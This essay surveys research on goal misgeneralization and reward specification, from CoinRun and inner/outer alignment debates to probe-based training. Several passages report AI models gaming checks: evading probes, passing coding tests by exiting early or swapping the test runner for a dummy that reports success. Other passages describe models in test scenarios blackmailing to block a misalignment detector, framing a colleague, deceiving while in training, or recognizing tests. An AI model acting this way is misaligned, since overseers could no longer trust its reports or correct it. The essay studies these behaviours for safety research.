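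Training against a probe might teach a model to hide the property the probe detects instead of losing it. Wehner and Fritz checked for this by training new probes on the model afterwards. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new probes scored 0.93 when the model had been trained with one probe, but only 0.77 when it had been trained with the text classifier. The model had not learned to hide its toxicity from probes in general, though Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and call their results noisy. They chose toxicity as a proof of concept, knowing that it is easy to detect in text. The original probe was also trained on the text classifier's labels, so it could detect activations that accompany toxic writing but had no independent information about why the model wrote it.

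Goodfire reports in *Features as Rewards* that using probes as rewards in reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. It also reports that the probe was still useful as a monitor afterwards. Here too, the probe detects a fault in the output, which people can often check against the facts.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Cundy and Gleave, who found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or sophisticated evasion, depending on the setup. Gupta and Jenner found that models learn to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that some other designs resist this. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that how designers use the probe also matters. If they add the probe's score directly to the quantity that training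 minimizes, the algorithm can calculate which changes to the network would fool the probe, but it gets no such direct information if they add the score to a reward.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, thinks the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He considers it more promising to keep a system's beliefs separate from its desires, as he thinks the human brain does. Some of the brain's rewards seem to depend on beliefs, since people can feel distress merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering. In such a system, a detector would read the beliefs, but the resulting rewards would change only the desires, so training would not directly shape the beliefs to evade the detector. Byrnes concedes that training could still reinforce a form of deception that the system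 happened upon and the detector missed. An imperfect detector of motives therefore brings back the earlier problem, because a system can earn the same reward by avoiding detection as by avoiding deception.

To train a probe to recognize an agent's reasons, designers also need examples of agents doing the same thing for different reasons, with each example labeled by reason. In CoinRun, the obvious way to get those labels is to move the coin and see where the agent goes. But designers who can do that can train on the new levels with the ordinary reward, which is how Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem. A probe would be more useful if designers could label reasons in some situations and then rely on it in others where no such test is possible, but they would then depend on the probe to generalize correctly.

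Even someone with full access to a network may be unable to tell why it took an action. In Koch and colleagues' agent, the critic assigned high value to the end wall, but the actor just moved right. A reward for acting for the correct reason would have to specify which part of the network determines the agent's reason.

### What counts as a reason

If a reason is an event inside the agent at the moment it acts, the reward function would check, for example, whether detecting the coin led the agent to go right. This would exclude an agent that ignored the coin and headed for the wall, but not every agent with a wrong goal. A network might use the same feature to recognize coins and other yellow objects, and so go after a yellow gem in a new level. Or the coin might guide it in familiar levels and the wall in unfamiliar ones. The reward function would still apply only to situations that came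 up in training, so the agent could act for the right reasons in all of them and still misgeneralize later.

Alternatively, a reason might be a disposition. On this account, an agent goes right *for the sake of the coin* only if it would have gone elsewhere had the coin been elsewhere. If the reward function checked this for every possible situation, only an agent that already had the intended goal could earn a reward, so goal misgeneralization would be impossible.

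Such a reward function might still not produce the right goal. An untrained CoinRun agent reaches its first coins by accident, so it would get zero reward for them and training would have nothing to reinforce. Designers could give partial credit to agents that would go to the coin in some of its possible positions, but they would have to test the agent with the coin in those positions or predict what it would do there. If a correct reward has to check the agent's disposition in every situation, then calling CoinRun's reward incorrect because the agent ran for the wall only repeats that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

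## Whether the training environment is part of the specification

Designers choose an agent's training environment as well as its reward function. If the specification includes the choice of levels, then CoinRun's specification was wrong even though its reward function was correct, because the coin was at the end wall in every training level.

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning gives this view some support. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution $p$ over starting states. The optimal policy is

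$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p}\left[V_\pi(s_0)\right],$$

where $V_\pi$ is expected total reward, as before. Changing $p$ can therefore change the optimal policy while the reward function stays the same. A CoinRun level is in effect a starting state, because it settles where the walls, enemies and coin are at the first step. Moving the coin changes $p$ and leaves the rest of the problem alone.

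Researchers draw the line between task and environment in different places. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments used in the field, defines the environment as the states, actions and transitions, and the task as the reward function and starting distribution. In those terms, CoinRun's environment and reward function were fine, but its task was wrong because of the starting distribution. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) includes the reward function in the model of the environment, while *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) specifies a task by the whole decision process with its reward function. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design rewards, takes the narrowest view of the task. It calls the reward function the "sole task-specific signal" and infers that the choice of reward function entirely determines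 what the agent learns. That is true only if everything else stays fixed. The paper's objective is an average over starting states, and Langosco and colleagues changed what their agents learned by moving some of the coins.

Designers often use the environment to decide whether a reward function is right. According to *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), when a language model writes the reward function, methods typically involve running it, examining the resulting behaviour and revising it. This can only find faults that show up in that environment. On the standard CoinRun levels, the wall team's function would pass as easily as the coin team's.

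### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the best-known argument for counting the environment in 2020, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Let $D$ be the training distribution and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The policies that are optimal in training form the set

$$\Pi^*(R, D) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

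Wentworth calls training outer aligned only if *every* system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. In this notation, a reward function and a training distribution are correct together if every policy in $\Pi^*(R, D)$ behaves acceptably in deployment.

Now suppose that training produces a policy $\pi$ that behaves badly in deployment. There are two possibilities:

- $\pi$ is in $\Pi^*(R, D)$. The highest possible training reward is then compatible with bad behaviour in deployment, so $R$ and $D$ were not correct together.
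- $\pi$ is not in $\Pi^*(R, D)$. Some other policy would have earned more in training, and the training algorithm failed to find it.

A specification in which $R$ and $D$ are correct together rules out the first possibility, so goal misgeneralization can come only from incomplete optimization.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition. It also applies equally well to things without goals. Wentworth's opening example is a virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island but might not spread well on the mainland. The virus has no goals, and its failure to spread would be a loss of competence.

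If the training environment is part of the specification, then CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, was incorrectly specified, because an agent that always runs to the end is optimal in every standard level. Some other examples were still correctly specified. In one, ordinary training produced mice that misgeneralized even though one in a hundred training mazes had the cheese away from its usual corner. Ignoring the cheese was not optimal in those mazes, so the reward function and the mazes were correct together and the optimization was at fault. Goal misgeneralization can still happen under a correct specification in this stricter sense, but there is much less evidence for it.

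### Birth control and masturbation

Wentworth illustrates the two possibilities with human evolution, treating reproductive success as the objective and our ancestors' environment as the training environment. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so a disposition to want them would not have reduced reproduction, and even a human perfectly adapted to that environment could have had it. In the modern environment, the same disposition does reduce reproduction. Wentworth calls birth control an outer alignment failure because reproductive fitness in the ancestral environment was the wrong objective for producing reproductive fitness in the modern one.

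Masturbation was available throughout human evolution. Wentworth supposes that it wasted some effort, but too little for evolution to remove it quickly, and that a more thoroughly optimized human would probably not do it. He counts it as a true inner alignment failure, caused by incomplete optimization.

The second example rests on a guess about prehistory. A commenter, who admitted to having no medical education, suggested that masturbation might have been harmless or even useful, for instance by getting rid of ageing sperm cells before a period of frequent sex. If so, it was optimal in the ancestral environment and does not illustrate incomplete optimization. In machine learning, too, we can only distinguish incomplete optimization from behaviour that was optimal in training if we know whether a better policy existed there. This is easy to work out for CoinRun but not for a language model.

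In the birth control example, Wentworth's definition implies that the ancestral training became misaligned with its objective around the time the pill went on sale, even though nothing about human evolution changed then. Whether a specification is correct in this sense therefore depends on the deployment environment. If people had only used the CoinRun agent on standard levels, both its specification and the wall team's would have been correct.

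### Objections and a restatement

In the discussion under the post, Ngo mainly objected that the definition would make almost every failure an outer alignment failure, because training never matches deployment exactly and designers can't simulate every dangerous behaviour. He wrote that most plausible threats involve an AI that gains access to capabilities it did not have in training. He added that even failures that training did include could count as outer alignment failures, because one can always say that the relevant situations were too rare in the data. In the mice example, one could blame either the mazes or the optimizer.

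Wentworth replied that outer alignment requires an architecture that is robust to the changes that matter, not identical environments. He cited causal structure learning, which aims to learn what causes what, as an approach that promises this robustness. This weakens his definition, which covered *all* systems that do well in training, because a robust architecture only helps if it excludes some of them. Whether a set of levels is good enough then depends on the network that trains on it, so the reward function and the environment no longer determine by themselves whether outer alignment holds.

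Ngo also complained that Wentworth was departing from common usage. He quoted Christiano, Hubinger and one of Hubinger's co-authors, who all described inner alignment failures in systems that do well on the training distribution. Wentworth answered that he was drawing out what other people's definitions implied, and that he had taken his definition of outer alignment from Hubinger. Hubinger said he had meant the average to run over all data, including deployment data, so outer alignment as he defined it depended only on the objective.

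Their disagreement about deception shows why this matters. The system in Shah's second pull-request scenario, for example, behaves well only because it notices that it is in training. Wentworth says that if such a system is optimal in training, the outer objective must be at fault, because it gave the highest score to a system that is not good. Hubinger says that deception is always an inner alignment failure, because a deceptive system has to misbehave on some data point and so cannot be optimal over all of them. They could be describing the same system with the same rewards, since Wentworth averages over the training data while Hubinger averages over all possible data.

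Adam Shimi objected to the word "every". He thought it practically impossible to find an objective for which all optimal policies are aligned, and wanted to ask instead whether *some* optimal policy is. The CoinRun agent's training passes this test, since an agent that goes for the coin is also optimal on the standard levels. Shimi wanted the distinction so that people could discuss whether to change the objective or the data. But as with the red exit doors, the test cannot show which to change from training data alone, because the wall team's reward also passes.

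Wentworth later added an update to his post. He now thought that Hubinger and Ngo were treating generalization error as an inner alignment failure more or less by definition, and leaving it out of outer alignment. On their definitions, he wrote, his core argument becomes

$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalization error} + \text{full optimization} \Rightarrow \text{alignment}.$$

He found this division of the subject reasonable, although he still thought the names were misleading. Hubinger said he had never separated inner alignment from systems that optimize internally. But he agreed that his notion of outer alignment excludes generalization error, and that such errors can occur in systems with no internal optimizer.

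The participants therefore ended up agreeing that a good objective and full optimization on the training data do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward function and was close to optimal on its training levels, but it generalized badly. Whether that failure counts as a fault in the specification depends on how "specification" is defined, so no experiment could show either side to be wrong.

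### Whether any training environment could be correct

One commenter applied Wentworth's definition to an extreme case, in which every input carries an extra digit that is 0 in training and 1 in deployment. The commenter counted even this setup as an outer alignment failure, because it replaces the instruction "Be aligned" with "Be aligned during training."

The digit matters because it makes every deployment observation new, and a visible date could do the same. Suppose that deployment can produce some observation $o$ that training never produces, and that a bad enough action at $o$ would make the agent's behaviour unacceptable. Take any policy that is optimal in training and change only its action at $o$ to the bad one. The new policy earns the same reward in training, so it is still optimal, but it behaves badly in deployment. $R$ and $D$ were therefore not correct together. A commenter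 on Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) similarly argued that a system that has memorized the answers in a finite dataset scores perfectly on it, yet does not seem aligned.

Wentworth's definition, read strictly, requires that training be able to produce every observation where a bad action would matter. Designers can meet this requirement for a closed game if they can list what may appear in it, but they can't meet it for a system that reads the news or talks to strangers.

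Even complete coverage may not be enough, because the right frequencies can matter too. Wentworth gives the example of a system that diagnoses cancer from MRI images. An image doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so with unlimited data the same image would sometimes come from a patient with cancer and sometimes from a patient without. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data and 60% do in deployment. The most accurate answer in training is "no cancer", but in deployment that answer is wrong 60% of the time, even though the training data included the image, every label was true, and training found the optimum.

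For reinforcement learning, Hubinger defined the optimum relative to the environment the system will meet in deployment. This avoids the difficulty, but then only the deployment environment itself is sure to be correct, and designers rarely have it in advance. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* he also concedes that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept if the original reward function isn't well defined over the whole world.

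Kirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in different terms. They write that it is easy to design problems in which a system cannot generalize to new situations without strong knowledge of them, and that any chance of generalizing depends on further assumptions about how training and test situations are related. Anyone who includes the environment in the specification must therefore include such assumptions too, or accept that almost no specification for a system in the real world is correct.

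### Environment design as specification

Researchers who train game-playing agents and robots treated the environment as something to specify long before anyone counted it as part of a correct reward. Kirk and colleagues describe a game as a collection of levels, each determined by a *context*, such as the random seed that generates it. A designer chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and in some problems the training algorithm can change how often each training context comes up.

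CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of games that researchers use to measure generalization. The standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of seeds. But if every seed puts the coin at the end of the level, an agent that ignores coins and heads for the end can still get an excellent score, because the seeds vary the terrain without separating the coin from the end. Kirk and colleagues make a related criticism, that relying purely on procedural generation limits how precise the research can be, and they recommend combining it with factors that experimenters can control directly. The coin's position was not such a factor until Koch and colleagues modified the game to vary it.

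*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) addresses the difficulty of choosing a distribution of training environments. Designers who want to train a simulated robot to pick objects out of a warehouse bin must decide how the objects might lie, and listing every edge case may be impossible. Under the paper's approach, designers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles, and an algorithm chooses the values.

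Their algorithm trains two agents in the same generated environments: a *protagonist* (the agent the designers want) and an *antagonist*. A third network generates the environments, and its score is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which serves as an estimate of regret. In CoinRun, a level with a misplaced coin could earn this network 10 points if the antagonist got the coin and the protagonist ran past it. A level with an unreachable coin would earn it no points, since both agents would fail.

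Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that minimizes the largest regret succeeds wherever success is possible. They assume that some policy can succeed in all those cases, that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the range of rewards within each class is smaller than the gap between the classes. CoinRun's rewards of 10 and zero easily satisfy the last condition. The guarantee covers only the parameters that the designers left free. If the coin's position is not among them, no choice of values will move the coin. The designers no longer have to say how often each situation should occur, but they still have to identify what could vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* likewise assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels once something identifies them.

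### Broader training for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they select prompts. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) treats randomized simulations and reinforcement learning on language models as versions of one procedure, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks a batch of tasks or prompts, evaluates the current policy on it and uses the results to choose the next batch. An automatic checker may reward answers correctly on every prompt, but a developer or an algorithm still has to choose the prompts.

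Seth Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, proposes choosing training examples with dangerous decisions in mind. Training might include a user who argues persuasively that the model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control, or an argument that the model's real goal differs from the one in its instructions. Herd wants to broaden both the kinds of decision and their contexts, so that developers need not rely on good conduct on small tasks carrying over to large ones.

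He gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks with three and five tines. A fork with four tines is new but lies between familiar cases. A fork with six lies beyond them in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below a glass table lies beyond them in several. The remedy is to include more of the awkward cases in the training data and to think carefully about how the network should classify them.

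It is far from clear that such broadening would give a language model adequate coverage. One commenter had asked researchers for a couple of years how to tell what is inside a language model's training distribution, without getting a good answer. The commenter also pointed out that covering even slightly more of a high-dimensional space makes the examples in it far sparser. If situations varied along 100 independent dimensions, widening each by 10% would multiply the volume by $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. Herd replied that abstract dimensions such as honesty probably matter most, but that nobody knows how models divide them up. A model rewarded for honesty might learn the intended goal of being honest, or the proxy goal of being honest when someone can tell. Only situations in which nobody seems able to tell would distinguish the two.

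Such situations are hard to stage. Another commenter said that Anthropic seemed to have tried something close to Herd's proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and that this made the model better at recognizing tests. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired, but thought more varied examples should help. A model that can recognize a test has something like the extra digit in its input. Adding staged emergencies then extends coverage less than it appears to, because the model may treat them as a different kind of situation from real ones.

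Herd sees another danger in conflicting training. Suppose developers trained a system to seek power ruthlessly and then, as a last step, trained it to conclude that it was a helpful assistant who would never seek power. If the system reasoned well, Herd would expect it to decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. Adding the right situations to training may not be enough if the rest of training teaches conflicting goals.

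What a model learned earlier can also change what it learns from the same data. Anthropic describes a toy experiment in which two models first trained on different written specifications, one explaining a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by pro-American values. Both models then trained on identical examples of the cheese preferences, and each generalized to the value in its own written specification. If the situations in which a model trains are part of the training specification, this earlier training seems to be part of it too. However, later training can outweigh the effect of earlier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes giving a model the size of o4-mini an intermediate stage of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. In situations unlike that training, further reinforcement learning outweighed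 its effect.

### Dividing responsibility between the reward and the training process

Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, suggests that people disagree about such cases because they have not said what the reward function is responsible for. His example is a question-answering AI system that is rewarded for correct answers and kidnaps people to force them to ask easy questions. The reward function looks faulty because a penalty for kidnapping would have discouraged this. Yet rewarding correct answers and penalizing incorrect ones seems exactly right for a question-answering system, and one feels that it should have learned not to kidnap anybody without a special rule. Leong thinks the reward function would plainly be incomplete for a system meant to act on the full range of human values. For a narrow system, he says, one has to decide how to divide responsibility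 between the reward function and the training process.

That decision affects what a diagnosis tells an engineer. The table applies both conventions to three failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | Reward function judged alone | Reward function judged with the training levels | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin team's agent ignores misplaced coins | Correct | Incorrect | New levels |
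| Wall team's agent ignores misplaced coins | Incorrect | Incorrect | New reward function and new levels |
| Mouse runs to the corner, although 1% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere | Correct | Correct | Better optimization, or more such mazes |

An engineer needs to judge the reward function both alone and together with the training levels. By judging the reward function alone, the coin team can see that its code doesn't need changing, but it can't distinguish its failure from the mouse's. Judging the reward function together with the levels distinguishes those two failures and shows the coin team that more training on the same levels won't help. However, it doesn't distinguish the coin team's failure from that of the wall team, whose code needs rewriting.

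Each convention can also mislead in public discussion of failures. A developer who judges the reward function alone can truthfully call it correct even if the training levels never tested the goal, which makes a foreseeable omission sound like bad luck. A critic who counts the environment can call the specification incorrect after almost any failure in the outside world, since no finite set of situations covers everything a system may meet there. The word "correct" then doesn't distinguish careless designers from careful ones. Shimi admits, about his own version, that replacing one acceptable objective with another is sometimes easier than finding the right training data, so the part blamed for a failure need not be the part changed to fix it.

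Leong's proposal works best if designers make the division before training, because afterwards each side can choose the division that suits it. The part assigned to the training process would have to be more definite than "generalize well". *Coverage driven alignment* recommends borrowing a method from engineers of self-driving cars, who list the dimensions that tests must cover, such as weather, type of road and the behaviour of other road users, and check how the car handles various combinations. A similar list for CoinRun would have included terrain, obstacles and enemies, and a colleague reading it might have asked why the coin's position was missing.

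## Judging a reward by what training on it produces

Designers may not mind whether a reward function describes the intended goal, as long as training on it produces an agent that pursues that goal. On this view a reward is correct if it works. Let $\text{Train}(R, D, M, \omega)$ be the policy that results when model $M$ trains with reward function $R$ on training distribution $D$, where $\omega$ again stands for the random numbers that training uses. The reward function is then correct in its effect if

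$$\text{Train}(R, D, M, \omega) \text{ pursues the intended goal.}$$

### Turner's chisel

Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment with perfect labels, makes the best-known case for thinking about rewards this way. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticizes a common plan for building safe AI systems, in which designers write an objective that captures what people want, train a system on it, and get the system to care about nothing else. Turner thinks designers don't need such an objective, because a reward shapes a network as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

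One of his examples is a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may start by giving the dog a treat for lifting its front paws. Rewarding this misdescribes the goal, but it helps produce a dog that stands. CoinRun is the opposite case, because its reward function described the goal perfectly, but training on it did not produce an agent that pursued that goal.

Turner's metaphor fits the way training algorithms use rewards. In the simplest version of a *policy-gradient method*, which adjusts a network to make rewarded actions more likely, an episode with total reward $G$ changes the parameters by

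$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$ as quickly as possible. The reward is a single number that determines how far they move, and whether they move forwards or backwards. The direction itself depends on the network and on what the agent did.

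An invented agent with only two weights shows what follows from this. It can go left or right, and it detects the coin with strength $x_{\text{coin}}$ and the end wall with strength $x_{\text{wall}}$. These strengths are fixed features of its design. Its preference for going right is

$$z = \pm\, w_{\text{coin}}\, x_{\text{coin}} \pm w_{\text{wall}}\, x_{\text{wall}},$$

with a plus sign for an object on its right and a minus sign for one on its left. In training, both objects are on the right. Each rewarded step to the right raises $w_{\text{coin}}$ in proportion to $x_{\text{coin}}$ and $w_{\text{wall}}$ in proportion to $x_{\text{wall}}$. If both weights start at zero, they end at $k x_{\text{coin}}$ and $k x_{\text{wall}}$ for some positive $k$. In a test level with the coin on the left and the wall on the right, the preference for going right is therefore

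$$z = k\left(x_{\text{wall}}^2 - x_{\text{coin}}^2\right).$$

Each agent goes to whichever it detects more strongly, the wall or the coin, even though both trained on the same levels with the same reward function. Real networks are far more complicated, but the mice seem to have behaved similarly, since they became more likely to run to the dish when extra grids marked it.

Turner also argues that designers should not want a system to adopt its training objective as its goal. Suppose a grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A sufficiently capable system that values the grader's score will search for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this kind will have weaknesses that make this possible. A system that values diamonds has no reason to look for these weaknesses.

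Turner cites humans as evidence for this. People have reward circuitry in their brains, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not trying to maximise his reward. Turner infers that human values arose without people coming to pursue their own reward. He guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the common plan, which would roughly halve the odds in its favour. In the dialogue that ends his post, an opponent objects that people built aeroplanes without flapping wings, and Turner agrees that AI systems and humans differ in important ways.

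The practical disagreement is narrower than Turner's title suggests. He accepts that designers of a chess program should reward it for winning and not worry about what a reward for taking the queen would teach it, because a program can check who has won. He also thinks that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour and penalize bad behaviour. Nothing in his argument implies that the coin team should have rewarded its agent for something other than getting the coin.

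### What this sense gives up

If a reward is correct only when training on it produces the intended goal, then by definition goal misgeneralization cannot occur under a correct reward. Under this definition, the coin experiment shows only that 10 points for the coin was an incorrect reward for that agent on those levels.

Turner does not propose this definition. He would rather stop describing reward functions as aligned with a goal, and instead discuss the kind of thinking designers want from a system and how a reward might instil it. That seems wise, because "correct" loses most of its usual meaning under this definition. To tell whether the coin team's reward was correct, a colleague would have to train an agent and test it in every kind of situation that mattered, because reading the reward's code would not be enough.

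The answer would also apply only to that agent. In the example with two weights, the same reward function is correct for a network that detects coins strongly and incorrect for one that detects walls strongly. It could even be correct for one random seed and incorrect for another. Designers could allow for this by asking how often training succeeds,

$$q(R, D, M) = P_\omega\left(\text{Train}(R, D, M, \omega) \text{ pursues the intended goal}\right),$$

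but correctness would then be a matter of degree, and it would still change with the architecture and the levels. If the wall team happened to use a network that strongly preferred coins, its reward would be correct in this sense, although the team had written down the wrong goal.

The definition is not much help with prediction either. Turner doubts that researchers will have a precise theory of which training produces which values before they need one, though he expects easier discoveries along the way. Rohin Shah compares the usual picture, in which training finds a policy that earns a lot of reward, to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's picture to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with.

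### How much the rewards would have to change

Ngo also judges rewards by their effects, but his causal definition attributes a failure to the training rewards only if they were its main cause, and otherwise to inductive bias. To make this more precise, he suggests measuring how much designers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few rewards had a large effect on it and were easy to correct, the failure is clearly one of outer alignment. If inductive bias towards the misbehaviour was so strong that hardly any change to the rewards would have prevented it, the failure is clearly one of inner alignment. He thinks methods for tracing a model's outputs to particular pieces of training data might provide this measurement.

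The advantage of this definition over scoring the agent's behaviour with the original reward function is that nobody has to decide what that function returns in situations that never arose in training. The coin team's agent and the wall team's agent received identical rewards, so they get the same diagnosis.

Ngo extends the criterion from behaviour to goals. He defines a policy's goals as features of outcomes that its network represents internally and that correlate strongly with the network's estimates of those outcomes' value. A goal is *final* if this correlation holds when other features stay the same, so the policy values it for its own sake. A misaligned goal is then an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it.

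To find out what training on corrected rewards would have produced, designers would have to repeat the training. Changing an early reward changes the policy, which changes what the agent does next and therefore which rewards it receives, so designers cannot work out the result by correcting entries in the finished list of rewards.

CoinRun raises another difficulty for Ngo's measure. The coin and the end wall were always together on the standard levels, so it is hard to see how changing the rewards would have helped, as long as they depended only on behaviour. By Ngo's measure, the failure must therefore be due to a strong inductive bias. But Langosco and colleagues largely corrected it by moving a few of the coins, which would hardly have worked if the network had been strongly disposed to ignore coins. The rewards could not correct the failure because the levels never separated the coin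 from the wall. Ngo has no separate category for a poor choice of training situations.

The same ambiguity affects his reasons for expecting highly capable systems to be strongly biased towards misaligned goals. One is that systems with many different misaligned goals could earn as much reward as an aligned system by acting deceptively. Another is that a system able to do many tasks could extend its goals to very new tasks in many ways. Both are reasons to think that rewards will leave the goal undetermined. Bad goals may well outnumber good ones, but neither reason shows that a network will favour a bad one.

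Shah thinks that classifying failures by their causes is generally better than the alternatives for informal thinking, but he objects that a failure often has no single root cause. If some of the feedback was slightly wrong and the system also generalized badly, someone has to decide which was primary. Ngo acknowledges that both factors contribute to every action a policy chooses.

### A faulty reward with two remedies

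An experiment on language models illustrates this objection. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit faulty rewards in coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others *emergent misalignment*. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built their own version with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta.

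They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases. An honest solution would fail those tests, but the model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning whatever the tests expected. The system prompt, the standing instruction before each task, contained hints about these tricks. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

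Jose and Stastny then tested the models on tasks unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misaligned AI. In another, it was a trading assistant that could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to give the AI a larger role. An automated auditor also tested each model in 101 other scenarios. The combined misalignment score rose as the models began to cheat, and ended between 0.25 and 0.36 in the individual runs. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

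Two changes reduced this broader misbehaviour. One was to patch all the loopholes so that cheating no longer earned a reward. The other, known as *inoculation prompting*, was to leave the loopholes open and add a statement to the training prompt, such as "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with this statement still learned to cheat, but on the unrelated tasks they scored about as well as models that had never learned to.

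The failure therefore required both the faulty reward and the way the model generalized from it. A table with invented, simplified scores shows why this leaves the main cause undefined.

| Misalignment score | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that permits cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | 30 | 10 |
| Patched tests | 10 | 10 |

Suppose developers both patch the tests and change the prompt. Whichever change they make first lowers the score by 20 points, and the second lowers it no further. The faulty reward therefore seems to have caused the whole problem if they patch the tests first, but the model's generalization seems to have caused it if they change the prompt first. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 10 points, which doesn't identify the main cause.

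Counting wrong rewards does not settle the question either. Nearly every successful solution was a cheat by the end, so developers would have had to correct a very large number of rewards, but they could have corrected them all at once by patching the tests. In Ngo's clear case of an outer failure, the wrong rewards are few and easy to correct, whereas here they were easy to correct but not few.

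The prompt may have made the rewards less wrong. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as changing the instructions to match the feedback, whereas developers usually try to improve the feedback. If a prompt makes passing the tests a model's only goal, a reward for passing them by a trick is arguably the right reward for that request. The reward function returns the same numbers, but they now fit what the model was supposed to do. In the weak sense, then, the prompt could be said to have corrected the rewards, even though the developers still don't want a model that cheats when it works for users.

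Wichers and colleagues also found that the method works on data without mistakes. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, to imitate answers to math problems for which the user had already proposed a solution. The user was always right in training, and every answer praised the user, agreed, and then worked through the problem. This taught the model to agree with users even when they were wrong. Most training prompts stating that the user was correct made the model less likely to do this, both on the same kind of problem and on others.

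In another of their experiments, every training example was a program that cheated on its test, and prompts that asked for such programs reduced cheating afterwards. So inoculation prompting can help whether the training data are wrong or merely ambiguous, and a developer who sees it work cannot infer which they were. (Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning and not reinforcement learning.)

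The method is also less dependable than these successes suggest. For the mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which inoculation prompting only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and a finding that part of the effect comes from training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. Wichers and colleagues found in several of their experiments that unrelated instructions worked poorly, so the content evidently matters too.

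### Different learners and the same faulty rewards

What a model learned beforehand also affects how much broader misbehaviour a faulty reward causes. Jose and Stastny tried to teach a model the prompt's message before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debate.

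It then trained on the same exploitable problems and ended up more misaligned than the models that had read no such documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test, but the result was similar when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suspect that the documents strengthened, rather than overrode, an association between reward hacking and misalignment that the model already had from pretraining. In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, did make the model reason that way after it learned to cheat.

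Other groups have found less misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself, or none. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but their behaviour elsewhere was inconsistent. In a version where the models learned about the loopholes from documents, two runs of the same model with different random seeds framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. Even the comparison runs of that model, which had no loopholes to exploit, drifted slightly towards misalignment.

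Their attempts at inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit, but misalignment was already rare, so a prompt had little to reduce. One of them agreed in the comments that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some new tasks. But training made essentially no difference to their behaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour.

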